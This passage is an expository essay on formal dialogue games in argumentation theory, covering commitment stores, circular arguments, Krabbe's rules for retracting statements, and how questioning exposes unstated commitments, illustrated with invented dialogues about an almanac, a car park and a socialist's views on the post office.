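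Mackenzie treats silence as consent throughout. If Wilma claims *p*, it enters Bob's store as well as hers, and stays in his until he challenges it. If she offers *q* as her reason for *p*, both also become committed to "if *q*, then *p*". *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), which describes a later system based on Mackenzie's, defends this principle on the ground that we mostly believe what people tell us. That seems reasonable for small talk, but less so for a persuasion dialogue, which begins because one party doesn't believe what the other says.

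The principle would be unfair if players also had to answer for every remote implication of what they had let pass. Mackenzie therefore replaces full logic with "immediate consequence", which covers only short steps. From *p*, "if *p*, then *q*" and "if *q*, then *r*", the statement *q* follows immediately but *r* does not. A player can demand a resolution when the other player's commitments are immediately inconsistent, and the other player must then retract one of them. A player can also demand one when the other challenges an immediate consequence of his own commitments. The challenger must then accept the statement or retract one of the commitments that imply it. So if Bob is committed to those three statements, he may challenge *r*, but if he challenges *q*, Wilma can make him accept it or retract either *p* or "if *p*, then *q*". If he accepts *q*, then *r* follows immediately from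 his commitments, and Wilma can lead him to it in the same way.

#### How the system blocks a circle

A test for validity cannot detect circular arguments, because they are valid. Kacprzak and Yaskorska point out that "*p* because *p*" rests on a tautology, "if *p*, then *p*". Mackenzie's system detects circular arguments by recording challenges as well as statements. A player who asks "why *p*?" adds "why *p*" to his own store, and nobody may claim a statement while the hearer's store contains a challenge to it.

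Suppose Wilma has a diary and a letter that mention each other. Let *p* be "the diary is genuine" and *q* be "the letter is genuine". Prakken gives the sequence of moves, and the commitment stores follow from the rules.

| Move | What happens | Wilma's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wilma claims *p* | *p* | *p* |
| 2 | Bob asks why *p* | *p* | why *p* |
| 3 | Wilma claims *q* | *p*; *q*; if *q*, then *p* | why *p*; *q*; if *q*, then *p* |
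| 4 | Bob asks why *q* | *p*; *q*; if *q*, then *p* | why *p*; why *q*; if *q*, then *p* |
| 5 | Wilma tries to claim *p* | Illegal, because Bob's store contains "why *p*" | |

If Bob had not challenged *q* at move 4, he would have been committed to *q* and to "if *q*, then *p*" while still challenging *p*, and Wilma could have demanded that he resolve this. At move 5 she must either give a new reason for thinking the letter genuine or withdraw the claim that it is. The rule also blocks longer circles, in which *p* rests on *q*, *q* on *r* and *r* on *p*, because the challenge to *p* is still on record. But it applies only to a statement repeated in the same words. If Wilma says "nobody forged the diary", Bob has to notice that this is her old claim reworded and challenge it again.

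A complete ban on using challenged statements as reasons would be too strict, because Bob may later accept other things that support *p*. The system in *Dialethic Dialogue* lets a player use a challenged statement as a reason if it follows immediately from other statements that the challenger accepts and does not challenge. It also numbers its entries and stores each argument as a package of the reason, the conclusion, the link between them and the challenge that prompted the argument, so the players can see why a statement is on the record.

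#### Arguing about the logic itself

In the system of *Dialethic Dialogue*, players may neither challenge nor withdraw a conditional that counts as an immediate consequence. This stops a player from escaping defeat by rejecting elementary logic, but it also rules out honest disagreement about logic. The philosopher John Woods used the system to show this for the rule that lets us infer *B* from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*". Some logicians reject that rule, but a player may question it in the game only if it is invalid, and the two sides disagree about whether it is. Mackenzie and the logician Graham Priest had suggested taking the rules of inference from the arguments people actually accept. *Dialethic Dialogue* objects that this also takes sides, since a classical logician may deny that usage settles what is valid.

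Kacprzak and Yaskorska let players dispute a particular inference, but only against a fixed logic. In their version of the car dialogue, Paul argues that a car without an airbag isn't safe, that his car has an airbag, and that it is therefore safe. He adds that this pattern of reasoning is a tautology, and that claim goes into his commitment store like any other. When Olga challenges it, they pause to test the pattern in a Lorenzen-style game, using a temporary store from which neither player can delete anything. Paul loses and admits that the pattern is not a tautology. He is now committed to both the claim and its denial, so Olga demands that he resolve the conflict, and he withdraws the original claim. Mackenzie's restricted logic demands less of the players, but this version is better at exposing a mistake in reasoning that both might otherwise have overlooked.

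### Assertions, concessions and turns in PPD

Walton and Krabbe's permissive persuasion dialogue, PPD, drops tacit consent and requires the players to respond to everything. It also separates *assertions* from *concessions* in each player's commitment store. A player must defend an assertion when challenged. A concession is a statement the player has granted, which the other side can use as a premise but the player need not defend. This distinction makes it easier to agree, because a player can grant a point for the sake of argument without having to find reasons for it. There is also a hidden store of "dark-side" commitments, which the player has never voiced.

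Before the dialogue, each player declares any initial assertions and concessions, and Black must have at least one assertion. In their first turns, White and Black concede or challenge each of the other's initial assertions. From then on, a player must reply in each turn to every move in the other's last turn, except concessions. If the other player has given an argument, this means conceding or challenging each premise and the unstated link from the premises to the conclusion. The player who gave the argument is committed to that link even though he didn't state it.

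Prakken illustrates the rules with a dialogue that uses letters in place of statements. The version below fills in invented statements and leaves out three irrelevant concessions. White asserts that the town doesn't need a bigger car park (*a*). Black asserts that the council should close the high street to cars (*d*) and that the street is congested (*e*). Black has also conceded that the present car park is rarely full (*f*).

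| Turn | Moves | Changes in the player's stores |
|---|---|---|
| White 1 | Challenges *d*. Concedes *e*. | Concessions: + *e* |
| Black 1 | Challenges *a*. Argues for *d*: closing the street would prevent accidents (*h*) and would not hurt the shops (*i*). Argues for *i*: most shoppers come on foot (*j*), and lorries can deliver at the back (*k*). | Assertions: + *h*, *j*, *k*; + "if *h* and *i*, then *d*"; + "if *j* and *k*, then *i*" |
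| White 2 | Concedes *j*, *k* and "if *h* and *i*, then *d*". Challenges *h* and "if *j* and *k*, then *i*". Argues for *a* from *f* and *j*. | Concessions: + *j*, *k*; + "if *h* and *i*, then *d*". Assertions: + *f*, *j*; + "if *f* and *j*, then *a*" |
| Black 2 | Argues for *h*: accidents fell when a nearby town closed its street (*l*), and if so, *h*. Argues for "if *j* and *k*, then *i*": shops need only customers and deliveries (*m*). Concedes "if *f* and *j*, then *a*". Withdraws *f*. | Assertions: + *l*, *m*; + "if *l*, then *h*"; + the links from these reasons to their conclusions. Concessions: + "if *f* and *j*, then *a*"; − *f* |

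White's second turn takes six moves, because Black's first turn contained a challenge, three premises that needed a reply and two unstated links. White concedes *j*, the claim that most shoppers come on foot, and then uses it as a premise, which gives White a duty to defend it. Black also holds *j*, so Black would have to retract it before challenging White to defend it.

White's argument for *a* uses only premises that Black already accepts. Once Black also grants the link, Black's commitments imply that the town doesn't need a bigger car park. The rules then require Black, in the same turn, either to concede *a* or to withdraw something that implies it. Black withdraws *f*, the claim that the car park is rarely full. This does the least damage to Black's case, since *f* was only a concession, whereas Black needs *j* to argue that the shops won't suffer. After two turns each, the players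 agree that the street is congested but still disagree about the street closure and the car park.

The duty to reply to everything has odd results. Black's argument for *h* uses the premises *l* and "if *l*, then *h*", so the unstated link is "if *l* and (if *l*, then *h*), then *h*". White may challenge this link in the next turn even though it is a tautology.

PPD also limits counterarguments. A player can question the other's reasons but can't argue for the opposite conclusion unless the player asserted that conclusion at the start. To fit Paul and Olga into PPD, Prakken has to let Olga declare at the outset that the car isn't safe. Even then, PPD can't reproduce the original dialogue. After Paul mentions the airbag, Olga must respond to his unstated link, "if it has an airbag, it is safe". If she grants both the airbag and the link, her commitments imply that the car is safe. If she challenges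 the link, Paul must argue for it in his next turn, which he never does in the original. Later, Paul can't object that newspapers are unreliable and can only challenge the link from their reports to Olga's conclusion.

The difficulty comes from the logic, which treats every link as strict. Olga would probably like to say that an airbag is *some* reason to think a car is safe, though other facts may outweigh it. She can't record that in PPD, where she has to either accept the link without exceptions or challenge it, although much ordinary evidence supports a conclusion only in the weaker way.

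### What the record is good for

Systems differ in how strictly they hold speakers to their recorded commitments. One of Prakken's systems requires a speaker's commitments to be consistent after every move, while Hamblin and Mackenzie allow contradictions until the other player demands a resolution. The second approach is closer to ordinary conversation, but it works only if the other player notices the contradiction. If both players hold the same contradiction and neither notices it, it can remain until the dialogue ends.

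The record also gives each side premises that the other will find hard to reject, as White showed with the car park. Letting a player treat the other side's statements as evidence is riskier. Prakken describes a family of systems, developed by researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, in which software agents reason from their own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. Suppose one agent believes *p* and the other has no beliefs. When the first agent claims *p*, the second can construct an argument for *p* from that claim and has no counterargument, so its only legal move is to concede, even if its designers made it sceptical.

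In many systems, the commitment stores also determine who wins. The proponent wins if the opponent becomes committed to the thesis, and loses if the proponent retracts it.

The stores don't show what anyone believes, though Walton thinks a commitment can be an important sign of belief. Walton and Johnson add that philosophers haven't agreed on a precise line between the two because they can't agree on what belief is. How good a sign a commitment is depends on how the statement got into the store. Olga explicitly accepted the statement about the airbag, but in Mackenzie's system she would have been committed to it merely because she hadn't challenged it, even if she hadn't been paying attention.

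Commitment stores also can't keep a conversation on topic. In Mackenzie's system, Wilma may claim *p*, Bob may respond by claiming an unrelated *q*, Wilma may ask about *r*, Bob may deny it, and Wilma may then retract *s*, which nobody had mentioned. All of these moves are legal. PPD is stricter because the players must answer each other, but a player can still add a question about any statement that the other isn't committed to. Walton and Krabbe accept that relevance in PPD depends partly on the players' willingness to cooperate. Prakken's later systems depend less on cooperation because they record which earlier move each new move answers, and can therefore rule out a reply that would not change who is winning.

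## When a statement may be withdrawn

Retracting a statement simply deletes it from a party's commitment store, but it is harder to say when a party may do this. Krabbe (1999) begins *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* by noting that people dislike it when others go back on their word. If you promise your partner to be home at six because guests are coming to dinner, then call to say you will be home at ten, you need a serious reason. Less solemn remarks bind people too. If a host asks which vegetable you would like, and you say "endive" but are served rutabaga, something has gone wrong.

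### Why discussions need retractions and suffer from them

Suppose someone asks you whether a witness is trustworthy, and you say yes. She concludes that you should both accept his statement, and you reply that perhaps he isn't so trustworthy after all. If you can do this every time, she can never build a case. An accurate record doesn't help her, because you admit what you said but no longer stand by it. Hamblin's Why-Because system has this weakness, since both players can keep withdrawing commitments forever. Walton connects it with the lack of explicit rules for winning and losing, which leaves the game with no way to hold players to their commitments.

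But a discussion can't succeed without a retraction, because it ends in agreement only if the proponent gives up the thesis or the opponent gives up her doubt. Krabbe shows both endings in two short dialogues between Peter, the proponent, and Olga, the opponent.

| Move | Peter gives up his thesis | Olga gives up her doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding. | Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding. |
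| 2 | Olga asks why. | Olga asks why. |
| 3 | Peter admits that maybe it isn't. | Peter answers that the almanac forecasts it. |
| 4 | | Olga agrees that they can count on it. |

Krabbe counts both dialogues as successful. The one on the left contains no argument, but Peter doesn't need one if he gives in at the first critical question. If he is allowed to give in after an hour, it is hard to see why he shouldn't be allowed to do so at once.

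There are other reasons to allow retractions. People change their minds, so a model that forbade retraction would be hard to apply to real discussions. A person who kept every claim despite cogent arguments against it would hardly be reasonable. And someone whose statements conflict has to give one of them up. In one of Krabbe's examples, a man says that he never answers a question, then agrees that this was his answer to a question, and has to retreat to "sometimes". Hamblin's "resolve" demand forces retreats of this kind.

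Krabbe's *problem of retraction* is to find rules that allow retractions when they are reasonable or necessary, and forbid or penalise them when they would wreck the discussion. Put another way, the problem is to determine when a retraction is a fallacy.

Walton and Krabbe's solution has no single rule for all cases. How freely people may retract a statement depends partly on the type of dialogue. Walton explains that an inquiry generally doesn't permit retraction, because the parties try to build only on premises they have established, so that they never need to take one back. Krabbe thinks the rules can be fairly relaxed when people deliberate about what to do. Persuasion dialogues vary, and a single one can change as it goes on. Walton describes discussions that start loosely and tighten up as the parties begin to insist on exact definitions and explicit premises. After that, it may be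 harder for either to retract anything.

### Six kinds of commitment

The rules also depend on the kind of commitment the party wants to withdraw. Krabbe classifies statements to which a party has openly committed itself, using at most three questions for each.

1. *Must the party defend the statement if the other side challenges it?* If so, it is an assertion, which is either a thesis the party started with or a reason it has given. If not, it is a mere concession.
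2. *Can the party withdraw the concession during this dialogue?* If not, the concession is fixed. Krabbe calls it an axiom if both parties agreed to hold it throughout, and a principle if it expresses a deep commitment of one party.
3. *If the party can withdraw the concession, must it justify doing so?* If so, the concession is a presumption. If not, it is a free concession.

| Kind | Example | Can the party withdraw it? | Must it say why? | What it costs |
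|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial thesis | Peter's claim that the skating weather is holding | Yes | No | The party loses the dialogue, or the part about that thesis |
| Reason | Peter's claim that the almanac forecasts it | Yes, unless the dialogue is completely rigorous | No | The party loses the argument that used it |
| Free concession | Olga's admission that the almanac forecasts it | Yes, in a permissive dialogue | No | Often nothing, but other commitments may have to go too |
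| Presumption | The almanac's reliability, where people generally rely on it | Yes | Yes | The party takes on a burden of proof |
| Principle | Olga's own deep trust in the almanac, once she has admitted it | No | Does not arise | The party can only leave the dialogue |
| Axiom | A basic principle of medicine in a discussion between doctors | No | Does not arise | The party can only leave the dialogue |

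**Assertions.** Withdrawing an assertion means giving in to the other side, and Krabbe sees no point in making people argue for that. Every assertion is also a concession, since the other side may use it as a premise. But a party can withdraw the assertion and keep the concession. Peter, for example, might stop defending the almanac but still let Olga argue from it. As Prakken notes, PPD therefore has separate moves for withdrawing assertions and concessions.

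**Free concessions.** Suppose Peter asks Olga to grant that the almanac is right, and she does. If he then asks why she thinks so, he commits what Krabbe regards as a subtle straw man fallacy. Olga never asserted that the almanac was right, and may have accepted it without evidence so that Peter could continue his argument.

It is less clear whether Olga may take such a point back. In another version, she grants that the almanac forecasts fine weather but doubts that it is reliable. Peter cites John, who insists that the almanac can't be wrong about this. Olga then wonders whether the almanac contains the forecast at all, though she had already granted that it does. This looks evasive. Krabbe would rule it out in a rigorous dialogue but thinks a permissive one might allow it, since she made the concession freely. He would not let Peter demand that she justify the retraction in either case,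 because they would end up arguing about her change of mind instead of the weather.

**Presumptions.** Krabbe introduces a new pair, Wilma and Bruce, and supposes a general presumption that the almanac is trustworthy. Wilma argues from the almanac that the skating weather is holding. Bruce says "So what?", accepting that the forecast exists but questioning its worth. Wilma replies that he usually trusts the almanac, and asks why he doesn't this time. Bruce now has to defend his doubt. A party who only doubts ordinarily has nothing to prove, so a presumption reverses the parties' roles while they argue about it.

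Walton had defined a presumption as a commitment of both parties that stands until someone brings enough evidence to refute it. Krabbe defines it as any concession that a party must give a justification for withdrawing, however the concession entered the dialogue.

**Principles and axioms.** Peter could also tell Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely and that her whole position depends on it. If she admits this, she reveals one of her dark-side commitments. Krabbe suggests that she should then be unable to withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue. Peter himself may be using the almanac only for the sake of argument. An axiom, by contrast, binds both parties, but only because they agreed on it for this discussion. For example, doctors may treat a principle of medicine as an axiom even though philosophers may dispute it.

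Krabbe keeps principles fixed within a conversation because Olga would otherwise be tampering with her own deepest commitments. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a sudden change of mind, but the rule also applies to honest changes. If Peter's questions make Olga realise that her faith in the almanac was silly, she has to end the conversation and start another before she can argue from her better view.

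### Internal stability adjustment

Statements in an argument depend on one another, so withdrawing one may leave others without a purpose. Walton and Krabbe's rule of *internal stability adjustment* deals with what happens to a party's own arguments when it withdraws a reason. Krabbe illustrates it with an argument by Peter that uses four statements:

- *p*: the fine skating weather is holding;
- *q*: John reports that the almanac forecasts it;
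- *r*: John's reports are right;
- *s*: the almanac is right.

Peter states only *p* and *q*, but his argument also needs *r* and *s*, so he is committed to all four.

| Move | What happens | Peter's assertions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter claims *p* | *p* |
| 2 | Olga asks why *p* | *p* |
| 3 | Peter argues from *q*, relying on *r* and *s* | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* |
| 4 | Olga challenges *s* | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* |
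| 5 | Peter withdraws *s* and points to the weather reports (*t*) | *p*, *t* |
| 6 | Olga challenges *r* | *p*, *t* |

At move 5, Peter gives up the almanac, and the rule removes *q* and *r* from his commitments together with *s*. John's honesty no longer matters, because his report was about an almanac that nobody relies on any more. If Peter lost only *s*, he would still be committed to *q* and *r*, and Olga could go on questioning him about John's honesty. Under the rule, her challenge at move 6 attacks an argument that Peter has dropped, which Krabbe calls a straw man. Peter keeps *p* because he is still defending it, now with the weather reports.

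When a party withdraws a statement, the rule also removes any reasons the party gave for it. If Peter had defended the almanac by saying that it was right last winter, that claim would be removed too, along with any reasons he had given for it, any reasons for those reasons, and so on.

Reed's *Commentary on Krabbe* (1999) responded to the paper at the conference where Krabbe presented it, and Krabbe reports that it convinced him the rule went too far. The rule treated all the premises for a conclusion as if they worked jointly, as *q*, *r* and *s* do. Argumentation theorists call such premises *linked*. Premises that each support the conclusion separately are *convergent*. Suppose Peter had said that the weather would hold because the almanac forecasts it, and also because the barometer is high. If he gives up the almanac, the barometer is still a reason, but under the original rule he would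 have lost that reason too. Krabbe therefore restricts this part of the rule to linked premises.

The correction is clearly right for the barometer, but people can't always tell which kind of argument they are dealing with. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) questions whether the distinction is real, and quotes the argumentation theorist James Freeman, who calls the problem of separating the two kinds "vexing". Suppose Peter cites a clear sky, a north wind and a high barometer, none of which would convince anyone alone. If he then withdraws the wind, Olga may say that his argument has collapsed, while he may say that most of it is left. Krabbe's rule can't settle this, because they have to classify the argument before they can apply the rule.

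#### How the rule catches a double standard

Internal stability adjustment also makes some concessions disadvantageous to withdraw. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Wilma and Bruce each defend a claim, and both use the almanac.

| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wilma claims that the fine skating weather is holding. |
| 2 | Bruce claims that it isn't, because a storm is coming. |
| 3 | Wilma points out that the almanac forecasts a good skating season. |
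| 4 | Bruce grants this, but adds that the almanac also forecasts a storm. |
| 5 | Wilma asks why the almanac should be any good. |
| 6 | Bruce asks why, in that case, she thinks the skating weather is holding. |
| 7 | Wilma gives up the almanac and cites the weather reports. |

Wilma's argument at move 3 works only if the almanac is reliable, so she has asserted that it is. Bruce may use this assertion against her, and does so at move 4. At move 5 she tries to stop him from using it. But she also concedes everything she asserts, so she can't deny him a premise and keep using it herself. She has to let Bruce rely on the almanac or give up her own argument from it. She gives up the argument, and nobody may ask her to justify that. She thereby loses the only reason she had offered so far, and without the weather reports she would have had no other argument for her thesis.

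### External stability adjustment

The rule of *external stability adjustment* requires a party that accepts all the premises of the other party's argument, including the unstated ones, to accept the conclusion. To refuse the conclusion, it must refuse at least one premise. This is why Black had to withdraw the claim about the car park in PPD. Prakken adds that PPD players can't withdraw a statement that their other commitments still imply.

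The consequences can run through several arguments. Krabbe's example again has Peter defending *p*, the claim that the skating weather is holding. This time he builds his case in two layers:

- he supports *p* with *q*, that the almanac forecasts it, and relies on *r*, that the almanac is right;
- when Olga questions *q*, he supports it with *s*, that John told him so, and relies on *r*′, that John is right.

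Olga grants that John told him. Peter asks whether she now agrees that the skating weather is holding, and she says that it depends. She then has to go back over what she has already granted.

| Step | What Olga refuses | What she must refuse next | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* | *q* or *r* | *q*: did the almanac really forecast it? |
| 2 | *q* | *s* or *r*′ | *s*: what exactly did John say? |
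| 3 | *s* | Nothing, since Peter gave no argument for *s* | |

Only the last refusal takes back something Olga had granted, because she had already questioned *q* and had never accepted *p*. It would have been easier for her to doubt the almanac's reliability at step 1 or John's at step 2, since she had granted neither.

Whether Olga may withdraw *s* depends on what kind of commitment it is. If it is a free concession, she can withdraw it in a permissive dialogue. If it is a presumption, she has to explain why she no longer accepts it. If she has used *s* in an argument of her own, withdrawing it will destroy that argument through internal stability adjustment. If it is a principle or an axiom, she can't withdraw it and has to look for another premise to refuse. If she can't refuse any of the premises, she must accept that the weather is holding.

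It also leaves Olga to choose which premise to give up. *Argument Revision* (2016) offers a systematic way to find the options, based on theories of how a rational person revises beliefs. For an argument from *a* and *b* to *c*, it gives four ways to stop accepting the conclusion:

- drop *a*;
- drop *b*;
- drop the rule that leads from them to *c*;
- accept a new statement, *d*, that conflicts with *c*.

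Krabbe's rule has no counterpart to the last option, which in Olga's case might involve a storm warning on the radio. The aim is to change as little as possible, which doesn't always mean withdrawing the fewest statements. If Olga relies on John for half of what she believes about the town, she may lose less by giving up two minor claims than by ceasing to trust him.

### Telling fair changes of mind from unfair ones

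Krabbe's classification explains why the same words can be fair in one conversation and unfair in another. In the earlier example, you called a witness trustworthy and then doubted him. If you merely granted the point in a relaxed discussion, you may take it back. If you used his testimony in your own case, you may still take it back, but you lose that part of your case. If both of you agreed at the start to treat him as reliable, you can't take it back without ending the discussion. Hamblin's "no commitment" applies to all these withdrawals alike.

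These rules, however, mainly restrain people who argue for something. An opponent who asserts nothing has no arguments of her own that internal stability adjustment could damage. If all her concessions are free, external stability adjustment barely restrains her either, because it only requires her to withdraw a premise, which she was happy to do anyway. Krabbe also lets Peter demand a short rigorous dialogue on whether her position implies the disputed point. If she loses, she must concede the point, but she can take that concession back later if she also withdraws one of the concessions Peter used to win. A stubborn sceptic can therefore still retreat one step at a time. She can do so less freely than in Hamblin's game, because each retreat removes something she had said and because presumptions and fixed concessions may prevent her from retreating further.

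The classification also leaves out doubts, although Krabbe says that withdrawing a doubt needs different rules from withdrawing a statement. This gap is surprising, since a proponent succeeds precisely when the opponent gives up her doubt. Suppose Olga accepts Peter's thesis because of the almanac and starts doubting it again five minutes later. If her acceptance was a free concession, external stability adjustment would let her return to her doubt provided she also gave up one of his premises. That seems sensible, but it goes beyond the rules Krabbe gives.

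#### Who decides that a presumption is in force?

When Wilma demanded that Bruce justify his doubt about the almanac, Krabbe had simply assumed a presumption in its favour. He mentions several ways a presumption can arise: one party may introduce it during the dialogue, both may agree on it in the opening stage, or it may hold generally in the discussion's field. The parties can check an agreement against the record but not a general practice, and Bruce might well reply that nobody he knows trusts almanacs about the weather.

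Bruce and Wilma would then be arguing about who has the burden of proof. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, extend a set of rules for persuasion dialogue to regulate such disputes. They also observe that people who dispute the burden of proof are often disputing the exact form of a rule used in an argument. Wilma's rule might be that the weather will be as the almanac forecasts *unless* there is some reason to distrust it, in which case Bruce has to give a reason. But if the rule is that the weather will be as forecast *provided that* the almanac is reliable, Wilma has to show that it is. Once they see this, they know what they disagree about, though they still have to decide which rule to use.

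A third party could decide for Wilma and Bruce. Prakken describes a system in which a third party may reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that whoever questioned a statement has to argue against it. This is meant to stop players from avoiding defeat by endlessly asking for reasons. It works well in a court, where somebody has the authority to rule this way, but Wilma and Bruce have no such third party.

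Theorists disagree about what a presumption is. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) compares the modern accounts and finds that they vary widely. *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions* concludes that presumptions are a by-product of other things. For example, the principle of charity, that we should interpret others favourably, already covers the presumption that people are speaking truthfully. Krabbe can avoid most of this debate because he defines presumptions by how people withdraw them. But his definition doesn't help Bruce, who wants to know whether he owes Wilma a justification at all.

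#### When a speaker ought to retract

Krabbe's rules specify when a party may withdraw a statement and when the course of the argument means it must. If Peter privately stops believing in the almanac halfway through, the rules don't require him to say so, and he can go on using it as long as Olga hasn't challenged it.

In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) study this further duty with a formal model of a legal assistant. A client asks how long she has to appeal a decision. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and says 30 days, then learns the limit is 15. The first answer was honest, and discovering the mistake doesn't make it a lie. Icard and colleagues prove that a duty to be honest at the moment of speaking never requires a correction in such cases. They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*, which forbids a speaker from letting someone go on believing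 a statement the speaker no longer believes.

Persistent honesty and a theory that judges actions by their consequences both require the assistant to correct the mistake while the client can still appeal. Once the deadline has passed, a correction can't prevent the harm, so the consequence-based theory permits silence, but persistent honesty still requires the assistant to speak.

In their model the duty applies only if the speaker thinks the listener would find the statement credible, since otherwise there is no false belief to correct. In a persuasion dialogue, it would therefore matter most for premises that the opponent has accepted on the proponent's word. Olga doubts that the skating weather is holding, so Peter is hardly misleading her about that. But if she has agreed that the almanac forecasts it, and he then discovers that he was reading last year's edition, he ought to tell her.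 Unlike the other rules of a dialogue game, which apply to moves that both players can see, this one depends on a change of belief that only Peter knows about.

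## How questioning brings out unstated commitments

Peter knew that he had misread the almanac and could have told Olga. People also rely on things they have never stated, sometimes without noticing, and the other side's questions can reveal these commitments. Walton called this the maieutic function of dialogue, from the Greek for skill in midwifery, because Socrates claimed to help people give birth to ideas by questioning them.

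### Why an unresolved discussion may be worth having

Walton uses the idea to answer the common complaint that arguing over politics or ethics seems to leave people no better off. On this view, they cite reasons on both sides but never reach a conclusion, whereas a scientific inquiry at least produces hard evidence. Walton grants that such discussions rest on plausible presumptions, not knowledge, but he thinks the complaint overlooks what people learn about themselves. By defending their views against someone who disagrees, they find out what they are deeply committed to and where their reasoning is weak. They may also become less dogmatic and more tolerant of the other side.

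Forrai (2016), in *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue*, traces this idea through Walton's work. In 1984 Walton remarked that people may end an argument with the same statements they began with and still have learned what both of them deeply hold. By 2007 he had included this benefit in his definition of persuasion dialogue, whose main goal was now to resolve *or clarify* an issue. He also distinguished persuasion dialogue from critical discussion partly because he thought the theory of critical discussion failed to recognise that a conversation can succeed without settling the original disagreement.

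### Two ways to bring a commitment into the open

Walton's games divide each player's commitment store into a light side, which holds openly stated commitments, and a dark side, which holds the rest, which are out of sight. A player can easily acquire a dark-side commitment without noticing. According to *A dialogue model of belief*, this can happen when someone asserts two statements that together imply a third, or gives an argument that works only with an unstated premise. Krabbe adds that the other party may infer such commitments from a person's background, or from what the person has said and done outside the conversation.

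Walton and Krabbe's main example is George, a committed socialist. Fed up with postal strikes, he argues that private enterprise should take over the post office. His friend Bob asks how George can say that, since socialists don't think private enterprise should run state functions.

Walton's 1984 game CBV (the V stands for "veiled") addresses the weakness in Hamblin's game that a player can answer "no commitment" to every question. In CBV, if a player says "no commitment" to a statement on his dark side, the statement moves to his light side. A player wins by showing that his own thesis follows immediately from the other player's commitments. If neither player does so within an agreed number of moves, the game is a draw.

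Suppose Bob's thesis is that the state should run the post, and George's dark side contains the statement "if the post is a public service, the state should run it". Their game might go like this:

| Move | What happens | Change in George's light side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | George states that private companies should run the post. | + private companies should run the post |
| 2 | Bob asks whether the state should run the post if it is a public service. | |
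| 3 | George answers "no commitment". | + if the post is a public service, the state should run it |
| 4 | Bob asks whether the post is a public service. | |
| 5 | George says that it is. | + the post is a public service |
| 6 | Bob shows that George's last two commitments imply that the state should run the post, and wins. | + the state should run the post |

George's answer at move 3 backfires because it puts on record the statement he wanted to avoid. Walton describes the transfer as a sort of penalty, since the player may be unable to withdraw the statement at once and the other side can use it as a premise. George could have saved himself at move 5 by denying that the post is a public service. Calling Bob's conditional false at move 3 would also have worked, because the rule applies to a reply of "no commitment" but not to an outright denial.

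In PPD, if Bob asks George directly whether he is committed to a statement on his dark side, George must concede it, even if he hasn't made a false move. He can't withdraw it afterwards, so it becomes what Krabbe calls a principle. Walton and Krabbe think that giving up such a deep commitment would change George's basic character.

They say George can either drop his proposal for the post office or keep it and refine his socialism, for example by allowing private companies to take over services that strikes have made unreliable. In their view, either choice makes a vague commitment more specific and consistent.

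However, the rules of PPD make the second way hard. The game has no move for modifying a commitment, so George would have to withdraw his general principle and assert a narrower one, but he isn't allowed to withdraw it. He can refine his socialism only if the commitment Bob exposed was already vague enough to allow exceptions.

### When the other party guesses wrong

Bob may also be mistaken about what George holds. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton discusses a version of the example in which Bob objects that George is a communist. The objection is a good one if George has often argued against exactly this kind of private service. But Bob is attacking a straw man if George isn't a communist, or if he is a mild communist who accepts private enterprise in some industries.

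Inferring a commitment from membership of a group is especially risky, since someone can belong to a conservative party without being conservative about everything. Walton gives the example of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. Critics objected that real conservatives should oppose government bureaucracy where private companies can provide a service. Defenders replied that they stood for "capitalism with a big heart". Walton thinks the critics had enough of a case to demand an explanation, but leaves open whether the Foundation had a good one.

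If George and Bob disagree about George's commitments, Walton would have them go back over what George said. George is in the best position to say what he thinks now, though he is still bound by his earlier statements. If he isn't there to answer, his critics should give him the benefit of the doubt.

### Forrai's objections

People sometimes come out of a discussion understanding their own view better without changing sides. Forrai argues that bringing a commitment into the open is not enough to explain this. He points out that in the 1984 game the dark side held statements the player didn't know about, but by 1995 it held statements the player hadn't expressed. Suppose you knowingly rely on an assumption and leave it out because you think your partner shares it. She asks whether you are assuming it, and you say "Sure I do." In PPD, the statement has moved from the dark side to the light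 side, but your ideas are no clearer.

Forrai also thinks the book's own examples don't involve hidden commitments. In one, Bob assumes that George is a socialist, and George can hardly be unaware that he is. In another, Bruce argues that it is right to let a fatally ill baby be born so that surgeons can transplant its organs. When he says that the baby would have a poor quality of life anyway, his opponent reminds him that his earlier arguments relied on the importance of saving life. But Bruce had already said that we must respect all life, so that commitment was on his light side. More generally, Forrai doubts that people can be unaware of deep commitments such as a belief in God.

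On Forrai's account, George's view changes. At first he opposes privatisation in a vague way. Bob's question makes him decide whether he opposes it always or only in certain cases, which he hadn't settled before. Because the new view keeps the central part of the old one, people describe such a change as the same idea becoming clearer.

Forrai therefore defines clarifying one's ideas as making one's views more coherent while keeping central elements of the earlier views. Views are coherent if they support and explain each other, don't contradict each other, and leave few unexplained exceptions. They also have to cover enough cases, because it is easy to be consistent by ignoring awkward facts.

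His example is an online debate about why people object more to inequalities of wealth than to inequalities of looks or intelligence. One participant revised her explanation twice in response to objections.

| Her explanation | The objection |
|---|---|
| People mind less about advantages that have a limit. Someone can only be so beautiful, but can keep accumulating money. | There are also limits to how white or how male someone can be, and people do mind those privileges. |
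| People mind less about limited advantages that are useful in themselves, as intelligence is. | Good looks aren't useful in themselves. They help because of how other people respond to them. |
| People mind less about limited advantages that are either useful in themselves or hard to stop others from rewarding. | |

She kept the idea of a limit throughout, so she could think she was defending a single view. But her last explanation covers race and sex, which the first didn't, and beauty, which contradicted the second. Her last explanation may still be wrong. By the same standard, George gains little if he exempts the post office from his socialism without explaining why. He needs a reason he can also use to decide about the railways.

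#### Is clarification a goal or a side effect?

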